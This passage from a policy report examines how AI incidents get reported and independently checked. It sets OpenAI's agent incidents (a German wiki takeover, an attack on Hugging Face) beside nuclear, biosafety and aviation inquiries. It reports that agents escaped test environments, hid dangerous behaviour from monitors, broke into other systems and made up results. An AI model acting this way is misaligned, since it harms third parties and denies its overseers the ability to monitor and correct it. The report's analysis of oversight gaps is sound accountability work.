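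California had not visibly acted on the request by the end of November, when Fischer and Presta described SB 53's reporting rules in their original form. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, to the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the companies covered, but not to its definition of a critical safety incident.

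### How a reporting law can reward not looking

A developer cannot know whether its model has deceived it without reading the model's logs, which takes time and may reveal something the developer has to report. Arnold and Llerena object that the state laws require a report only when the developer already knows about the deception, although reports are meant to produce that knowledge.

Suppose two developers each lose control of agents 20 times in a year. The first keeps full logs, has staff read them, and finds that in two cases the agents hid dangerous behaviour from its monitors. It must report both, which may lead to an investigation. The second deletes its logs after a week, notices only five of the escapes, and never works out whether the agents deceived anyone. It has discovered no critical safety incident, so it need not report anything and owes no penalty. New York's standard of reasonable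 belief is somewhat stricter, but it too depends on what the developer has learned.

A similar problem affects the risk assessments that California requires large developers to share. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The law sets no minimum standard for these assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company in this position has a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously. SB 53 slightly weakens that incentive, because a large developer must publish a plan for assessing these risks and can be fined for not following it. But the company writes the plan itself, and can make it easier to follow by keeping it vague.

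SB 53 also gives limited help to an employee who notices something the company has overlooked. It protects staff responsible for critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. An engineer who reported that agents had taken over a small German website probably could not show either, though California's general whistleblower protections might still apply.

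Biological rules avoid much of this problem by requiring a report when someone may have been exposed, before anyone knows whether the exposure did harm. With a trigger like California's, Canada's count for 2016 to 2022 would have included at most the few incidents behind its 25 suspected or confirmed infections, and omitted nearly all the other people exposed. The closest equivalent for AI would be a duty to report any agent that leaves its test environment, whether or not it deceives or injures anyone. Regulators would receive many trivial reports, and might miss an important one among hundreds about agents that briefly loaded a public web page.

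GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that reporting rules cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum standards for risk assessments and let companies submit some information in anonymous, aggregated form. A duty to preserve logs may be the easiest of these to enforce, because an inspector can spot a missing week of logs as easily as a skipped blood test.

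## Who can check an institution's account of its own accident

A laboratory's freezer lists and accident forms, like a developer's logs, are useful to the public only if somebody outside the institution can read them. Outsiders have four ways to check an institution's account of an accident. They can study whatever escaped, accept an invitation to look inside, get a government to demand the records, or listen to employees.

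### Traces outside the institution

In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that comes almost entirely from nuclear reactors. No government had reported an accident. Scientists compared the readings with weather data, much as Meselson's team had done for Sverdlovsk, and traced the release to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied any accident at Mayak, and Russian experts suggested that the ruthenium might have come from a satellite that burned up. The International Atomic Energy Agency found that no satellite carrying ruthenium had come down in that period.

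Even if the institution admits nothing, measurements like these can show that something escaped, when, and roughly from where, but not which equipment failed, who knew about it, or whether it had happened before.

Outsiders can occasionally infer what an institution knew from the traces it leaves. Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over on 21 and 22 June, just before the agents stopped posting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, concludes from this and other evidence that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face attack. The inference is reasonable, although a network address does not identify the person using it.

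An institution can clean up traces before outsiders reach them, as officials in Wuhan did at the market. It can also withhold the samples outsiders need for comparison, such as the strain in a laboratory's freezer that would identify an escaped germ.

### Three investigators at OpenAI

Investigators invited by an institution can read its internal records, but the institution decides which records they see and for how long. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes by acting on their own, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment.

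*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. The investigators agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. It also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the final week.

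The investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into other systems, or whether OpenAI had investigated the attack properly and planned the right repairs. They also did not cover the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

The three investigators had six days, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done and thought. That is about 72 transcripts per person per day, and many ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than anyone could read in the time. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI supplied the computing credits, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

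A few weeks earlier, METR had published its view of what a thorough inquiry needs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's investigators got only part of what it had said was needed.

| What METR said a thorough inquiry needs | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either |
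| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, which OpenAI selected and said it had not redacted |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Not covered, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days |

METR had also said that a narrower first inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner, and this one did. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they found gaps in the data. The investigators say they checked that the final data covered the vast majority of what the agents did and wrote during the attack.

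OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms, but the investigators could publish a statement on whether the redactions mattered. They wrote that, apart from gaps marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Without such a statement, a censored report can look exactly like a complete one. The statement also discourages a company from removing something embarrassing, since readers will learn that something important is missing. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response, but readers cannot see what they changed.

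The inquiry's agreed scope probably kept more from the public than the redactions did. By Mowshowitz's timeline, the agents' activity on the German wiki ended on 22 June, four days before the start of the period OpenAI had chosen, so it fell outside the inquiry and OpenAI did not have to redact anything about it. The dates also have an innocent explanation, since they cover the attack and the events leading up to it.

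Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation of such incidents. Critics reply that an inquiry is not independent if the company under investigation chooses the questions, can edit the result, and can decline to invite the same people back. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data for only one week (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He asked whether the company had refused any of the investigators' requests and called for mandatory independent audits.

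The report is good evidence of what the agents did during that week. The investigators had the agents' unedited reasoning, had no fee at stake, and were free to describe their own limitations. Hugging Face also had its own record of the attack, so an invented account would have been risky. But the report provides almost no evidence on whether OpenAI's monitoring was adequate, when its staff first knew, or how many similar accidents there had been. California and several members of Congress have asked about these matters, which OpenAI had kept out of the inquiry.

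The critics' worry about future invitations is harder to dismiss, because METR has since accepted another invitation to OpenAI, and an organisation that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. But it also has a reputation to lose if someone later shows that it missed or understated a problem. Nobody can tell from one report which incentive mattered more.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, to validate key findings and suggest improvements. CrowdStrike's experts may have seen far more than METR did, but they were advising OpenAI, and the public knows their views mainly through OpenAI's account.

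Invited investigators can also compare companies, which is very difficult to do from outside. In May 2026 METR published a review based on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from a test environment or making up results. The companies supplied the information voluntarily, so 44 is a minimum.

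### Evaluators who move in

In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the evaluators on 16 November. They will mainly assess current models and safeguards, not past accidents. But an evaluator who is already working inside the company when something goes wrong knows what normal operation looks like and can ask for the logs the same day.

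Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for Transluce staff to spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar faults. It says their access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment, has editorial control of its report, and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

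The most important restriction bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unreleased research prototype did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found that a similar prototype tended to break into other companies' systems, it could tell the board's committee but not the companies.

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential material but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

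That rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also weakens interviews as a source. An engineer's memory that managers ignored an alarm is most useful if no document mentions it, but Apollo could then publish the engineer's account only with the managers' consent. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the wiki, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

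Goodfire, by contrast, will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does less to help the public check what the company says about them.

OpenAI had published principles for outside assessors in September. The principles give a company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay makes more sense for an unrepaired software flaw than for news of an accident, which the company cannot undo.

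### Auditors for the White House

On 3 December six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The agreement carries out a voluntary accord they signed in September. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing the December deadline.

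There is good evidence that it matters who hires an auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists published a two-year experiment on this system in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had a sample of their readings checked. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

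The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the money alone. AI auditors would also be judging something harder to measure than chimney smoke, which gives a friendly auditor more room to be generous. The White House could copy the Gujarat arrangement by having the six companies pay into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

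### Investigators who can demand records

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aircraft accidents in the United States and serious accidents in other kinds of transport, and it does not need an invitation to do so. Since 1975 it has been separate from the Department of Transportation, whose own rules and inspectors may have contributed to a crash. Its investigators can enter the accident site, examine and copy records, test the wreckage, and issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce.

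The board still relies heavily on the companies involved, because nobody knows an aircraft as well as its manufacturer. It can make the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union "parties" to an investigation. They supply engineers and other specialists, who work under the board's direction, but they may not send lawyers or insurers. A manufacturer therefore learns what investigators are finding much earlier than the victims' families do, which critics have long considered unfair. The parties can propose conclusions but do not help write the board's analysis. The board can also withdraw privileges from a party that breaks the rules, as it did in 2024 when it cut off Boeing's access to information about one investigation after the company had discussed it with journalists.

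The board usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month. It later opens a public file with interviews, test results and other evidence, and publishes a final report on the probable cause, often a year or two after the accident. A company can object to the release of trade secrets, but the board can publish them anyway if public safety requires it. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood gave the equivalent decision to OpenAI. The board makes recommendations but cannot impose fines or order repairs. The Department of Transportation must answer recommendations addressed to it within 90 days, but may reject them.

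American law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's analysis and conclusions from evidence in lawsuits for damages, though courts generally admit its investigators' factual reports. A widow can use the flight data to sue the airline, but she has to pay her own expert to explain what it means. If juries could read the board's conclusion about who caused a crash, it would often decide the case. Companies would then treat the investigation as the first stage of the trial and tell their engineers to say as little as possible. Board staff would also spend much of their time testifying.

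Under the ban, a regulator can still fine an airline and a prosecutor can still charge its managers. The public can also read everything the board publishes, whereas secrecy protects American reports on dangerous pathogens.

California's attorney general can also issue subpoenas, but accuses OpenAI of answering them with blog posts and redacted messages. A company has more reason to resist an investigator who may sue it than one who only wants to prevent the next accident. An AI safety board might therefore get more cooperation than a state prosecutor with the same subpoena power, but it would not replace the prosecutor because it could not punish anyone.

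Even the NTSB cannot obtain a record that doesn't exist. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new Boeing 737 during an Alaska Airlines flight. Investigators found that workers at the factory had removed the panel and put it back without four bolts. Boeing's procedures required a record of that work, but the company had none, and its security cameras had recorded over the footage. The board could compel Boeing to name the workers on the team, but could not establish who had taken the panel off. Lawmakers and regulators require airliners to carry flight recorders so that the most important evidence is captured. No comparable rule requires an AI developer to keep every log of a test, or a laboratory to film its staff at work.

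Laboratories have a partial equivalent in the US Chemical Safety Board, which Congress modelled on the NTSB. Its investigation of a 2010 explosion at Texas Tech University, in which a graduate student lost three fingers, found that the same research group had already had two near misses and that the university had no proper system for recording and learning from them. University officials would probably not have volunteered these findings. But the board covers chemical accidents, and no similar body investigates laboratory infections in the United States. CDC and the Department of Agriculture enforce the rules on dangerous pathogens, but both also run laboratories that work with these pathogens.

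### No inspectors for the biological weapons treaty

Investigators with the power to enter another country's laboratories are rarer still. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague, which routinely visits declared sites. A member country can also demand a short-notice inspection of another member, which has no right to refuse, but no country did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Its members spent six years negotiating one, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and might expose the secrets of drug companies and defensive research.

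A country that suspects another of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention can ask it for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Russia had produced no convincing evidence, but even a well-founded complaint against any of the five permanent members would fail, because each of them has a veto.

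The United States, Britain and Russia agreed in 1992 to visit one another's biological sites. Foreign teams saw some civilian laboratories in Russia, but the arrangement collapsed before they could enter the military ones, including Compound 19 at Sverdlovsk. A permanent inspectorate would look for weapons rather than accidents, but if inspectors had visited Compound 19 every year and known which strains it kept, the Soviet government would have found it much harder to blame the 1979 anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat. WHO has no right to enter laboratories, so it had to negotiate the terms of the 2021 joint study in Wuhan with China.

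### Employees who talk

Employees can reveal what an institution knew and when, which is often the hardest thing for outsiders to establish. They can also tell investigators that a record exists, so that someone can ask for it. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". That remark alone does not show how many incidents there were or how serious they were, and one employee may have seen only a small part of the company. But the senator could use it to ask OpenAI for a full list.

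Institutions can limit what employees say by telling few of them about an accident, making them sign confidentiality agreements, or dismissing them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and dropped the condition.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

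The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. In their open letter, the researchers said he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed the letter to the company's safety committees. In it, they said former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

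Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. The messages to METR would show what the researchers shared, and OpenAI's records of similar cases would show whether it usually dismisses people for that, but neither is public. The dismissals could discourage other employees whatever the real reason was. An engineer who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest course is to tell outside evaluators as little as possible.

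Whistleblower laws would probably have given little protection to someone who told METR about an accident, because most of these laws protect only disclosures made to certain people.

| Employee | Whom the employee may tell | What it must concern |
|---|---|---|
| University technician on a federal grant | Congress, inspectors general, grant officials, police, courts, or the university's own investigators | Lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to the public, connected with the grant |
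| Scientist at a federal agency such as CDC | Almost anyone, including a journalist, unless a law makes the information secret | Lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to the public |
| Safety specialist at a frontier AI developer in California | The attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
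| Employee of an AI company in the European Union | The company or the authorities, and the public if they fail to act or the danger is urgent | A breach of the AI Act |

The whistleblower law for federal employees can protect disclosures to the press. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from some flights, because only an agency regulation had made the plan secret. That law would not protect an engineer at a private AI company who told a reporter that an AI agent had escaped.

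These laws usually offer a remedy only after an employee has been punished. An employee who is dismissed has to show that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, and may wait years for a decision. California's SB 53 makes this somewhat easier for AI safety staff. Once an employee has shown that the disclosure contributed, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The law also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, but this does not inform anyone outside the company.

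### Five questions to ask about an inquiry

An inquiry can be worth reading even if it does badly on one or more of these questions. The 2021 joint study had poor access and no power to compel anyone, but it still provided useful information on early patients. A narrow scope is no reason to discount what investigators found within it, but the lack of findings outside that scope is not evidence that nothing went wrong there.

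| Test | What to ask | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Who chose the records and the people to interview? | The investigators, who could also check for gaps | The institution |
| Scope | Who set the questions and dates, and what did they leave out? | The investigators followed the evidence wherever it led | The institution excluded its own decisions |
| Publication | Who can remove or delay findings? | The investigators decide, after hearing objections | The institution decides, and readers cannot tell what is missing |
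| Funding | Who pays, and who decides whether to use the same investigators again? | Someone with no stake in the result | The institution |
| Power to compel | What happens if the institution refuses a request? | A court can order it to comply | Nothing, or the investigators have to leave |
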